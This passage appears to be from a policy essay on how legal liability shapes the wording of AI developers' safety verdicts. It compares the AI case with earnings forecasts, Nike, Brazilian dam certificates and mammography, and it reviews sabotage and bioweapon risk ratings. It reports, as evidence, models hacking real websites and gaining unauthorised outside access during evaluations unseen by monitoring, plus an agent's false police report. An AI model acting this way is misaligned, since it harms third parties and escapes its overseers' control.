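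On these figures, securities law could plausibly change how a company words its claims, especially in a prospectus, but SB 53's fine could not. California's attorney general would have to prove 500 violations for the fines to match the $500 million loss. Raising the chance that the claim proves wrong from 5% to 20% would quadruple every cost in the table but wouldn't change which law matters most.

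The second factor is more important. Because shareholders have to prove scienter, 20% is probably too high for an honest developer's system card. If a careful developer's chance of losing is 2% with the verdict and 1% with the hedge, the hedge saves only $250,000 on average. The hedge is worth more to a company whose internal emails would look bad in court.

Even $4.5 million is small for a frontier developer. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in that much in about two hours. But expected cost leaves out the legal fees a company pays even when it wins, and the internal documents it may have to hand over. The people who approve a report also have their own incentives. A lawyer who lets a bold sentence through may take the blame for a lawsuit, but gets little credit from readers who found the sentence useful. So the wording could be more cautious than the company's own interests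 justify.

In the model, a hedge that is easy to add also removes nine-tenths of a company's legal incentive to test more thoroughly. Suppose better testing would halve the chance that the claim is wrong, from 5% to 2.5%. This would save the company $2.5 million in expected securities costs if it publishes the flat verdict, but only $250,000 if it hedges.

### Commercial reasons to be clear

A business choosing between two AI agents learns little if both developers write that they cannot rule out sabotage. It may prefer an agent whose developer gives a verdict and explains it. If clear verdicts raised that $20 billion in revenue by 0.1%, the gain would be $20 million a year, though only part of that would be profit.

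Anthropic's IPO filing shows that the company connects trust with sales. Ortutay reports that the company warned that models could develop faster than safety measures, making safety incidents, regulatory intervention and damage to its reputation more likely. Nolan reports that it also warned that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection. Both warnings are about harm from incidents and political conflict, so they are only indirect evidence that a company would lose customers by publishing a vague safety report.

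Regulators give developers another reason to be clear. Under the EU's Code of Practice, the most advanced developers are asked to justify why their risks are acceptable. An official who receives only statements that a developer "cannot rule out" various risks will probably ask for the documents behind them. A developer might therefore write one explanation for regulators and publish most of it.

A company's reputation can also suffer if it makes a bold claim that proves wrong. But a developer that is usually right still has reason to give clear verdicts, because it benefits from them in every report and is embarrassed only when one fails.

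### What lawyers advise

Some legal advice favours vaguer wording. In a June 2026 article on AI disclosure, Pao and colleagues, partners at the law firm Cooley, recommend plain, nontechnical language in public statements. They reason that courts are less likely to measure such language against a statutory or industry definition, as one did when it assessed Cruise's "Level 4" claim.

They also tell companies to check statements to investors for scope words such as "all", "every", "global" and "fully". A company's transparency report might describe an incident-reporting system that covers only one family of models. If the chief executive told investors that the system covered all the company's AI, investors could use the report to challenge the claim. Removing "all" would simply make the statement accurate.

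The advice about plain language is more worrying. In the invented report, it could turn "raises success by less than 20 percentage points" into "poses little risk to the public". The second version is easier to read, but no experiment could disprove it. The lawyers add that companies can still make general statements about safety, which courts often treat as puffery. A company that followed this advice could keep vaguely praising its own safety work while dropping the claims that outsiders can test.

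Calling a model "safe" could also increase legal risk under consumer law, which holds a company responsible for whatever a reasonable customer takes a sentence to mean. An ordinary customer may take "safe" to cover every kind of harm, and the company would then need evidence that the model is safe in all those respects. "Below our High threshold for biology" is a more limited claim.

The lawyers' other recommendations would make safety reports better. They want companies to document the factual basis for each claim before making it, and to use terms consistently. They expect legally required reports to be more specific than other public statements, and don't suggest removing technical detail from them. But they would have a shared group, including the securities disclosure team, review all AI-related statements. That would involve people trained to avoid shareholder lawsuits in drafting safety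 reports, whose readers need precise thresholds.

This one article by a single firm's lawyers shows that the incentive in the model is real enough for lawyers to give advice about it, but not how many developers follow such advice.

### Does SB 53 reward silence?

An online commenter argued that SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk gives companies a reason to say nothing. By declining an interview, a company avoids the risk that a court will later find something it said misleading. The commenter thought the problem would be worst for claims that went against prevailing opinion, as some claims about COVID-19 did.

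Another commenter replied that SB 53 also requires developers to publish detailed information about catastrophic risk, so penalizing false statements made in bad faith does more good than harm. The first commenter accepted that the act might be beneficial overall, but pointed out that it doesn't require anyone to write a blog post or appear on a podcast, so nothing in it offsets the incentive to stay quiet in those settings.

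The first commenter is right about the direction of the incentive, but the incentive is probably weak. The illustrative cost of a verdict under SB 53 was $10,000, and the good-faith exemption makes it lower still for an honest speaker. Executives have also kept talking since the act took effect. Ortutay reports that in September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned that in as little as six months to a year, AI might be able to direct large numbers of agents to seize control of the whole internet. But SB 53 might discourage reassuring statements more than warnings like this one, because an incident can quickly show that a reassurance was wrong.

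SB 53 doesn't allow a large developer to stay completely silent in a safety report, but it does allow the developer to leave out the conclusion, so reporting only the results is the closest lawful option to silence. This carries low risk under all three bodies of law as long as the results are complete and the company's marketing doesn't state the verdict that the report omits.

### Does documentation lower the risk?

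*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers reduce their legal exposure by documenting their safety work thoroughly. It focuses on negligence, the failure to take reasonable care, which is the usual basis for a lawsuit after an accident. A company can follow common industry practice and still be negligent. In a 1932 case, a court found a tugboat's owner at fault for lacking a working radio receiver, even though most tugs lacked one, because a radio was cheap compared with the lost cargo.

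A court might treat a voluntary standard as evidence of what a reasonable AI developer does. Kierans and colleagues give the example of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A developer with records of its tests, decisions and reasons could show that it had met such a standard. They cite research with judges, lawyers and insurers in the nuclear industry as evidence that thorough records of a company's governance can significantly reduce its liability and make insurance and finance easier to get.

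The argument is persuasive in the invented developer's case. The developer's records would show that it set the 20-point line before the trial and consulted outside biologists, which would help it in a negligence case and under SB 53's good-faith exemption. But it could get most of this protection from unpublished records, so the argument supports keeping records more strongly than it supports publishing a verdict.

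Documentation helps a company that does what it has written down, but it can also raise the legal exposure of one that doesn't. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that when a company publicly recognises catastrophic risks and commits to a safety standard, it becomes easier to argue that reasonable care requires following that standard. NIST's guidance on generative AI suggests having a plan to halt the development of a system that poses unacceptable risk. A developer that has warned of catastrophe and has no such plan could be worse off in court than one that never mentioned the danger.

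### When a warning becomes evidence

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the groups want a court order barring the companies from further developing products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

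The groups base much of their case on the developers' own statements about the dangers of AI. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, they quote Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly", and Elon Musk's comparison of AI development to "summoning the demon". They cite a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity" and a 2015 post in which Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. They also quote a milder remark by Meta's Mark Zuckerberg that superhuman AI raises "many important concerns", including whether humanity will keep control of it.

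The groups also cite Anthropic's IPO filing, in which the company warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the entire insurance industry could cover. They cite the amendment of 10 November, two days before they sued, though Nolan had reported the warning in October, when the first version became public.

The nonprofits are suing the developers partly because they believe the warnings in these passages. "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong," they write. Florida, by contrast, has accused OpenAI of making ChatGPT sound safer than it was. A company can't avoid a lawsuit like the nonprofits' by making its safety reports more pessimistic.

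The legal theory relies on California's unfair competition law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the groups call unlawful:

- letting AI systems recursively improve themselves;
- building artificial general intelligence or superintelligence;
- putting advanced models into use despite their catastrophic risks;
- putting models into use that hack other people's computers;
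- putting models into use that their developers may lose control of.

The groups also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to public health or to the public's use of property. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that, to establish standing, the groups say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threat. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in the Aetna case.

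The hacking claim probably has the firmest legal basis, because breaking into other people's computers is already illegal. A court would still have to decide whether a developer is responsible for what its agent did. It is harder to say which existing law forbids developing general intelligence. As of 13 November, no court had ruled on the suit and none of the companies had filed a response.

Courts usually exclude hearsay, meaning statements made outside court and offered to prove that what they assert is true. But they generally let a plaintiff use a defendant's own statements against it, and a chief executive's comments about the company's technology will often count as the company's own. OpenAI could object to Altman's 2015 post because he wrote it months before he helped to found the company. Anthropic would find it much harder to object to its own filing.

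The warnings are most useful for proving what the companies knew. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026) reports the groups' allegation that the companies knowingly created technology that poses catastrophic risks, and a series of quotations from company leaders supports the word "knowingly". But a general prediction of disaster doesn't prove that a particular product caused a particular harm. Anthropic made more specific admissions in its filing, disclosing that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). This disclosure supports the hacking claim much better than an estimate of the chance that AI goes badly, although Anthropic also said it had found no sign that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned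 tasks.

Anthropic therefore risked a shareholder suit under securities law if it left the break-ins out of its prospectus, but including them gave the nonprofits evidence for their own suit. A company in this position has good reason to disclose, because the possible damages under section 11 are large and the nonprofits' legal theory is untested.

However, the nonprofits are asking for an order that could cost more than any fine. In October, eight states also sued OpenAI, and Claims Journal reports that they want to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values. Suppose such an order would cost a developer $20 billion, and the developer's public warnings raise the probability of an order by 0.01 percentage points. The warnings would add $2 million to its expected costs, less than the $4.5 million a hedge saved in the securities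 example. If they raised the probability by 0.1 percentage points, they would add $20 million.

Staying quiet might not have helped developers much. Zuckerberg's warning was the mildest of those quoted, and the groups still sued Meta. They also open the complaint with incidents, including the July break-in by OpenAI's agents and a false report that an AI agent allegedly sent to the Philadelphia police. A developer that had given no alarming interviews could still have faced those allegations.

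Calling for a slowdown in response to the danger also carries some legal risk. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a September antitrust suit that accuses the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, potentially at their paying subscribers' expense.

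## What happened in other fields when stated conclusions carried liability?

There is no public record of an AI developer paying a penalty over a false safety verdict, and the figures in the expected-cost model were only illustrative. Company managers, engineers and doctors have a much longer history of signing conclusions that could land them in court if wrong, and researchers and regulators have recorded how some of them responded to that risk.

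### Company forecasts

Managers of listed companies often forecast earnings, although US law doesn't require them to. One manager might predict $1.20 a share, while another might give a range of $1.10 to $1.30 or say only that profits will fall. Investors learn more from a precise forecast, but they can also prove more easily that it was wrong.

*The Effect of Legal Environment on Voluntary Disclosure* (Baginski, Hassell and Kimbrough, 2002) compared managers' forecasts in the United States with those in Canada, where business conditions were similar but shareholder lawsuits were much less of a threat. Canadian managers issued forecasts more often, and their forecasts were more precise and longer-range. These differences remained after the researchers controlled for company size, growth, earnings volatility and several other factors.

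That is consistent with fear of lawsuits making people vague or quiet. But Baginski and colleagues also found that US managers were relatively more likely to issue a forecast when earnings fell, while Canadian managers issued more when earnings were rising. A likely reason is that shareholders who lose money often accuse the company of having hidden bad news, so a manager who announces it early has a defence.

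In *Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad News* (1994), a study of 93 Nasdaq companies in the 1980s, Douglas Skinner proposed that the threat of lawsuits gives managers a reason to disclose bad news early. Managers gave advance warning of about 25% of large negative earnings surprises, but of less than 10% of other earnings announcements. The warnings tended to be qualitative remarks about the current quarter, whereas good news tended to come as a number or range for the whole year. So the threat may have brought bad news out sooner, but in a form that was hard to check.

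In *Does Disclosure Deter or Trigger Litigation?*, Field, Lowry and Shu (2005) tested whether early disclosure gives shareholders something to sue over. They found no evidence that disclosure triggered lawsuits and some evidence that it deterred certain kinds. Their analysis accounted for the fact that companies expecting a lawsuit may disclose more, which can make disclosure appear to cause lawsuits in a simple comparison.

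The United States and Canada differ in more ways than any study can control for, so changes in the law within one country are a better test. Two studies of such changes reached opposite results. *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosure* (Bourveau, Lou and Wang, 2018) found that companies issued more forecasts after state laws made it harder for shareholders to sue directors on the company's behalf (a derivative suit). *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure* (Houston, Lin and colleagues, 2019) studied three legal events that raised or lowered the risk of a lawsuit. It found that companies issued fewer forecasts when the risk fell and more when it rose, and that the change was mostly in forecasts of bad news.

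Both results may be right. An early warning is a good defense against a claim that a company hid bad news from investors, but a weaker one against a claim of bad management. If so, whether liability leads to more disclosure depends on what people can sue over.

If developers respond to shareholder lawsuits as US managers seem to have done, their safety reports will contain fewer reassurances, such as "the model does not meaningfully help a novice", and plenty of loosely worded warnings, such as "we cannot rule out that it does". Anthropic's 93 pages of risk factors fit that pattern, though any company selling shares has to describe its risks.

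### Nike stops reporting

In 1996 and 1997, journalists and campaigners reported that workers in factories making Nike's shoes were underpaid, abused and exposed to toxic chemicals. Nike replied in press releases and letters to newspapers and university presidents. It said, among other things, that workers earned double the local minimum wage on average and that working conditions complied with local health and safety law. Marc Kasky, a California resident, sued in 1998, alleging that these statements were false.

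Two lower courts dismissed the case because they thought the free-speech guarantees fully protected Nike's statements. In *Kasky v. Nike, Inc.* (2002), the California Supreme Court reversed them by four votes to three. It held that the statements were commercial speech because Nike had made factual claims about its own operations to customers to promote its sales. The majority stressed that Nike could still defend its labour practices in public as long as it told the truth. At that early stage the court had to assume that Kasky's allegations were true, so it didn't decide whether Nike had lied.

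Nike published its first corporate responsibility report in October 2001. A year later, it stopped reporting while it asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case, according to Nike (2005). The Court accepted the case but dismissed it in June 2003 without deciding the issue. Nike and Kasky settled in September. Nike admitted no liability and announced that it would put $1.5 million into factory monitoring and worker programmes (Nike, 2003). It also announced that it would not publish its finished report for 2002, because of the California statute, and would keep limiting its public events and media work in the state. It skipped the 2003 report too, according to 3BL Media's *Nike report bites the dust despite Kasky settlement*.

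The $1.5 million settlement can't explain this reaction, because it was little more than an hour's revenue for Nike. The company had annual revenue of $10.7 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nike Settles Lawsuit Over Labor Claims*. But the California ruling still stood, and anyone else in the state could have brought a similar suit. Kasky had also asked for the return of money Nike had earned through false statements, which could have come to far more than the settlement.

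Nike's silence may have been partly tactical. Companies had warned that the ruling would have a "chilling effect" on public debate (Inter Press Service, 2003), and a company that had visibly stopped talking was the best evidence for that argument. Some commentators thought Nike had overreacted.

Nike resumed reporting in April 2005 with a 108-page report that was better evidence of factory conditions than the statements Kasky had sued over. Nike (2005) published the names and locations of more than 700 factories, which no other company in its industry had done. In the 1990s, Nike had told the public that workers were well paid and protected from abuse. After 569 of its own in-depth audits and 50 independent ones, it now listed wages, working hours, harassment and freedom of association as continuing problems.

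Nike's *Corporate Responsibility Report* for fiscal year 2004 explains why the company resumed reporting. Nike was still worried about the ruling but had to weigh that against its credibility, and more of its competitors were now reporting. It also had better systems for collecting data. The report hedges carefully in places. Nike wrote of its anecdotes and pilot projects that "we do not intend to imply success". It also disclosed that it had no comprehensive programme for verifying its data.

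The legal risk had also fallen. Since November 2004, California has required private plaintiffs to have lost money or property, and Kasky, who sued on behalf of the general public, might not have been able to bring his case under that rule. It is therefore hard to tell whether Nike resumed public reporting more because it had better evidence or because it faced fewer possible plaintiffs.

One company's behaviour is also weak evidence about companies in general. Nike cited a 2004 study which found that 72 of the world's 100 highest-revenue companies published annual sustainability reports. Many of those 72 must have sold to Californians, and the ruling evidently hadn't stopped them from publishing.

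### Brazil's dam certificates

Mining companies store wet waste behind dams. In Brazil, the owner of a large dam of this kind must file a stability declaration with the National Mining Agency (ANM) twice a year. An engineer signs the declaration, which either attests that the dam is stable or does not. Before 2019, engineers almost always attested that the dam was stable. Febrageo, the Brazilian federation of geologists, cites a 2017 inventory of 685 structures in the state of Minas Gerais. Owners reported that auditors had found 663 of them (97%) stable.

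On 25 January 2019, a dam owned by the mining company Vale collapsed near the town of Brumadinho and killed 270 people. Engineers from the German certification company Tüv Süd had declared it stable the year before. They had calculated a safety factor of 1.09 against liquefaction, a sudden loss of strength in the stored waste, although outside experts had recommended at least 1.3. (A safety factor is the strength of a structure divided by the load on it, so a dam with a factor below 1 should fail.)

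In 2022 the SEC sued Vale, alleging that it had manipulated safety audits since 2016 and obtained fraudulent certificates, and that the collapse of one of its dams had wiped more than $4 billion off its market value (SEC, 2022). Vale had assured investors in its sustainability reports that all its dams were certified as stable. This was literally accurate, since the dam had a certificate, and the dispute was over whether the certificate could be trusted. Vale settled in March 2023 for $55.9 million, about 1.4% of the lost market value. It neither admitted nor denied wrongdoing, and the SEC agreed not to oppose dismissal of the claims of intentional fraud, according to Bloomberg Law's *Vale to Pay $55.9 Million to Settle SEC Suit* (2023).

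The engineers had reacted long before that. Within days of the collapse, police arrested two Tüv Süd engineers and a Vale employee who had signed the declarations, though a higher court soon ordered their release. Mining Technology reported that by 1 April 2019, when many certificates came up for renewal, auditors had renewed 80 of Vale's and refused 17. The dams had not changed, but Vale (2019) explained that the auditors had re-examined all the available data with new models and more conservative assumptions about the strength of the materials. Vale added that losing a certificate did not reduce a dam's safety factor.

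ANM bars a dam from operating if its owner files a negative declaration or none. The table combines figures from ANM's *Resumo campanha entrega DCE março 2020* (2020) and *Resumo campanha entrega DCE março 2023* (2023).

| Filing period | Dams covered | Stability attested | Stability not attested | No declaration | Dams barred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 423 | 369 | 21 | 33 | 54 |
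| March 2020 | 431 | 384 | 31 | 16 | 47 |
| March 2023 | 451 | 411 | Included in the total barred | Included in the total barred | 40 |

Refusals rose from 21 to 31 between the first two periods. Nine of the ten additional dams had a positive declaration six months earlier, and Vale owned seven of those nine. Missing declarations fell by half over the same months. ANM welcomed the drop because an owner who files nothing may not know how unsafe the dam is.

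Here the verdicts that carried liability were clear, and many were negative. The form of the document probably helped, because an engineer can't write that a dam "may be stable in some conditions", and an owner gains nothing by staying silent. After the disaster, regulators kept the requirement in full and demanded new declarations within 30 days for all 88 dams built by the same "upstream" method, along with daily inspections (O Eco's *Governo determina inspeções diárias em barragens como de Brumadinho*). They then banned new upstream dams and ordered the existing ones decommissioned (MercoPress).

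Fear of prison may not have been the main cause, though. Brazil had tightened its rules, and engineers had learned something from the collapse about how such dams fail. Some refusals may also have been wrong, since an engineer who is punished only for certifying unsafe dams has an incentive to refuse sound ones. ANM's figures don't show how many of the barred dams were unsafe.

### Radiologists' fears and their decisions

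Radiologists may be sued for missing a cancer but rarely for asking for another scan. Recalling a patient after a screening mammogram is their nearest equivalent to saying "we cannot rule it out".

Elmore and colleagues (2005), in *Does Litigation Influence Medical Practice?*, surveyed 124 US radiologists and matched their answers to more than 550,000 mammograms they had read. About half had faced a malpractice claim of some kind. More than half said worry about malpractice had moderately or greatly increased the number of biopsies they recommended. But the researchers found no significant association between their experience or fear of lawsuits and how often they recalled patients.

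All of these radiologists worked under US malpractice law, so the study could have missed a fear of lawsuits that affected them equally. *Comparison of Screening Mammography in the United States and the United Kingdom* (Smith-Bindman et al., 2003) found that US radiologists recalled about twice as many women as UK radiologists but found cancer at a similar rate. Lawsuits could explain the higher recall rate, but Britain also has a national screening programme with its own targets and training, so the comparison has the same weakness as the one between US and Canadian managers.

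These studies measured recalls, not the wording of reports, so they are only indirect evidence about hedging. They do show why complaints about liability need checking. Radiologists believed that liability had changed their decisions, but the records of those decisions didn't support this. AI executives who complain that lawsuits force them to be vague could be mistaken in the same way.

Hedging a report may not protect a radiologist from being sued. Leonard Berlin, who wrote a long series of articles on malpractice in radiology, warned in *Pitfalls of the Vague Radiology Report* (2000) that an unclear report can itself lead to a lawsuit, because the patient's doctor may not realise they need to act.

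### Breach reports that nobody writes

After a cyberattack, a company usually hires a forensic firm to find out how the attackers got in. The firm's report would help the company fix its defences, but customers suing over the breach could use it to prove the company was careless. Under US law, some documents prepared for lawyers or litigation don't have to be disclosed, so the company's lawyers often hire the investigators themselves.

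This didn't work for Capital One, a US bank that suffered a large data breach in 2019. A federal court ordered it to give the plaintiffs its forensic report. The bank had shared the report with about 50 employees and four regulators, and the court concluded that the bank would have commissioned much the same report without any lawsuit. Other companies may therefore find it safer not to have such a report written.

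Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed more than 60 people in the field, including lawyers, investigators and insurers, for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*. They found that lawyers often told investigators to leave recommendations out of their reports or to write no report at all. Lawyers also restricted who could see the reports that did exist, sometimes even within the company. Insurers therefore struggled to learn which defences had failed. Interviews can't establish how many reports went unwritten, but some of the lawyers responsible described the practice, as did people affected by it.

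Insurers now want to avoid the same problem with AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim. Its contributors include staff of insurance companies, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Of the five fields, this is the most worrying for safety reports. Nike's readers could see that a report was missing, but nobody outside a company can tell that an investigator gave the findings by telephone. A developer could publish a clear verdict and still make sure its staff never put their doubts in writing. Kierans and colleagues argue that good records protect a careful developer, but breach lawyers evidently don't expect records to help their clients.

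### Why AI verdicts are harder to test

The five fields differ in how easily people can withhold a conclusion and in how soon events expose a wrong one.

| Field | Response to liability | Cost of giving no conclusion | When events test the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| US earnings forecasts | Vaguer and rarer than in Canada, with more early warnings | Low | Within months |
| Nike's factory claims | Silence, then a report with more data | Some loss of credibility | When someone inspects a factory |
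| Brazilian dams | More refusals to certify | The dam must stop operating | Very rarely |
| Mammograms | More caution by radiologists' own account, but no measured effect on recalls | High, since the patient is waiting for an answer | Usually within a few years |
| Breach investigations | Fewer written findings | Low | The breach has already happened |

In these five cases, people withheld or blurred their conclusions mainly when they had little to lose by doing so. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is plausible, and it suggests that AI developers facing liability would do the same. SB 53 lets a developer publish its test results without a conclusion and keep the model on sale.

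The last column is a bigger problem for AI. US radiologists have to put each mammogram into a standard category. One category, "probably benign", means the chance of cancer is no more than 2%, so results over many patients show whether a radiologist is too reassuring. Earnings forecasts get the same kind of test every quarter.

Outcomes provide almost no evidence of whether a verdict about catastrophic risk was right. Suppose one AI model has a 1% chance per year of contributing to a catastrophe and another has a 0.1% chance. The riskier model has a 90% chance of going ten years without contributing to one (0.99¹⁰), and the safer model has a 99% chance (0.999¹⁰). Ten years without a catastrophe is therefore only 1.1 times as likely with the safer model, although its annual risk is ten times lower. Both AI models would also be long out of date by then. Trout and colleagues report that the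 length of task AI agents can complete is doubling about every four months, or growing eightfold in a year, and they conclude that insurers' models based on past losses will always lag behind.

Dams are the closest comparison. If one in 430 fails in a year, an engineer who certifies all of them without inspecting any will still be right about 99.8% of the time. But dam engineers also calculate a safety factor, which a second engineer can check before a dam fails. At Brumadinho, the calculated safety factor of 1.09 was a warning on paper for months before the collapse. AI developers have no equivalent measure that covers all the ways a model could cause a disaster.

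They do have partial substitutes. A larger trial can test the claim that a model doesn't meaningfully help a novice, without anyone releasing a pathogen. Trout and colleagues want insurers to rely on evaluations of this kind in place of past insurance claims. If outsiders have the access and money to run such trials, they can put verdicts about capabilities through something like the radiologist's test. They can't do the same for a verdict that the remaining risk of catastrophe is "very low", because that risk also depends on how many people will try to misuse the model, how well the safeguards will hold and what else might go wrong.

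If events rarely expose a false safety conclusion, lawsuits over safety reports will mostly depend on internal documents, whistleblowers and outside tests. The exception is a lawsuit after a catastrophe, and the Brazilian case suggests how a court might reason in one. The judge who ordered the engineers' arrest wrote that the tragedy had shown their declarations to be untrue, according to O Eco's *Engenheiros que atestaram segurança de Brumadinho são presos*. She did not believe that such a large dam could break suddenly without any sign of weakness.

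Her suspicion may have been justified in that case, but the same reasoning would condemn a careful engineer who had put the chance of failure at 0.1% and was unlucky. A careful developer's best defence would be the kind of records Kierans and colleagues recommend, but a developer whose tests were poor has the same reason as a breached company to make sure no such records exist.

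## Have AI safety reports become more hedged, and did liability cause it?

US managers and Brazilian engineers seem to have changed what they were willing to sign when the legal risk changed. AI safety reports allow a similar before-and-after comparison, though over a much shorter period. California's legislature passed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft for its share offering on 1 June 2026. If fear of liability makes developers hedge, their conclusions about the same risk should have become vaguer around those dates.

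### Anthropic on sabotage and misalignment

Anthropic has repeatedly rated the risk that its own models will contribute to a catastrophe by sabotaging its work or otherwise acting against its intentions. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the models in use in the summer of 2025. Anthropic rated the risk again in a February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, and again in August and September.

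| Date | Document | Operative words | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Pilot sabotage report | "very low, but not fully negligible, risk of misaligned autonomous actions" | Verdict |
| February 2026 | Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 | "We argue that the overall risk is very low but not negligible" | Reasoned belief |
| August 2026 | Risk Report | "we assess risk to be only low due to increased uncertainty" | Reasoned belief |
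| September 2026 | System card for Claude Mythos 5.1 | "low rather than very low" | Verdict |

SB 53 took effect between the October and February reports, but the wording of the rating hardly changed. Anthropic added "We argue" and dropped "fully". The February report covered a newer and more capable model, so the same rating was a slightly bolder claim.

October 2025 is an imperfect baseline, because the governor had signed SB 53 a month earlier and Anthropic's lawyers could have read the report with the act in mind. But Anthropic (2025) said it had completed the primary draft by 20 August, before the legislature's final vote, and described its later edits as clarifications in response to reviewers.

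The risk rating rose from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, two months after the confidential IPO filing. This was a less favourable verdict rather than a hedge. As Mowshowitz describes it, Anthropic's argument divides the risk into misalignment the company knows about, hidden misalignment that affects most of a model's behaviour, and hidden misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. For each part, the company considers how likely the problem is, how much harm it would do, and how much of that harm the safeguards would fail to prevent. The higher rating reflected doubts about this reasoning.

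Hedging can be sensible because the argument behind a risk estimate may be wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer estimates the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, but sees a 10% chance that the argument for that estimate is badly wrong and the risk is 2%. The overall estimate is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.29%, nearly three times the original 0.1%.

Anthropic had good reason for its doubt, because its own monitoring had missed what its models did online. Mowshowitz notes that during one evaluation, the models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and that they hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only when it reviewed its records after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face.

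A company preparing to sell shares also has a legal reason to prefer the more pessimistic of two defensible ratings. The timing of the August change fits this explanation and the incidents equally well, so it doesn't favor either one.

### The other Risk Report verdicts

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic gave four ratings:

- automated research and development: "very low";
- sabotage: "very low but not negligible";
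- known chemical and biological weapons: "very low but not negligible";
- new chemical and biological weapons: "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

It summed these up as a belief: "We currently believe that risks are low for each of our priority threat models."

A claim can be less hedged without being better reasoned. The rating for automated research was the only one without a qualifier, and it was also the one that METR examined and found inadequately supported. METR cited significant problems with the rigour of the argument and with how Anthropic had interpreted its evidence.

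By August, Anthropic was less confident about this risk. According to an outside commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), one cause was that models now scored close to the maximum on the company's best task-based tests of research ability. The commentary says the rating stayed at "low", although February's was "very low". If someone who read all 186 pages can miss that difference, most readers probably learn little from the two labels.

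The verdict on known weapons had a different problem. In February, Anthropic listed "real-time classifier guards", automatic filters that block dangerous requests, among the protections for its most capable models. But according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, from May 2025 to April 2026 the filters didn't cover any traffic on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, though outside vendors had vetted those people.

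Anthropic disclosed the gap itself in August and, according to the commentary, also retroactively raised its rating for this risk. It had apparently not noticed the gap when it wrote the February report, so its natural defence would be SB 53's exemption for honest and reasonable mistakes. The disclosure suggests that Anthropic's main aim is not to avoid publishing anything that could be used against it. Mowshowitz, who was initially sceptical of these reports, now credits Anthropic with revealing alarming information that it didn't have to disclose.

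### How "cannot rule out" became common

Biological weapons allow a rough comparison between the three developers. The risk is similar in each case, though the companies define their thresholds differently.

In September 2024, OpenAI gave o1-preview a "medium" rating because the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. In May 2025, Anthropic took a new approach with Claude Opus 4, applying stronger safeguards because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for weapons help, even though it had not determined that the model had done so. OpenAI did the same with ChatGPT agent in July. In August, Google DeepMind added safeguards to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after the model set off an early warning, but before the company had finished checking whether the model had reached the threshold.

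| Date | Developer and model | Conclusion about biological weapons | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | OpenAI, o1-preview | Can help experts plan to reproduce a known threat | Verdict |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, o3 | Below the High threshold | Verdict |
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Possibly over the threshold; safeguards applied as a precaution | Cannot rule out |
| July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | No definitive evidence of High capability; treated as High | Cannot rule out |
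| August 2025 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Early warning triggered; more testing needed | Cannot rule out |
| November 2025 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro | Threshold not reached | Verdict |
| April 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | Threshold for known weapons likely crossed | Reasoned belief |
| September 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 | Can meaningfully help people with basic training make a known weapon | Verdict |

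(The April 2026 entry relies on an outside summary, *CB Threat Models*.)

All three "cannot rule out" entries predate the final vote on SB 53, and Anthropic's later conclusions are firmer than its conclusion about Claude Opus 4. These eight cases were prominent ones, not a random sample, but they suggest that developers hedge more when a model is close to a threshold. A developer can say with confidence that a weak model is below the threshold and that a very strong one is above it, but it often doesn't know about models in between. OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings followed the same pattern in 2026. The company first could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and four weeks later it stated that Astra had.

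Comparing the companies doesn't suggest that shareholder lawsuits caused the hedging either. Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, was the only publicly traded company of the three in 2025, yet Google DeepMind gave an unhedged verdict on Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI and Anthropic hedged while they were still private. This is weak evidence because one model's abilities have little effect on Alphabet's share price.

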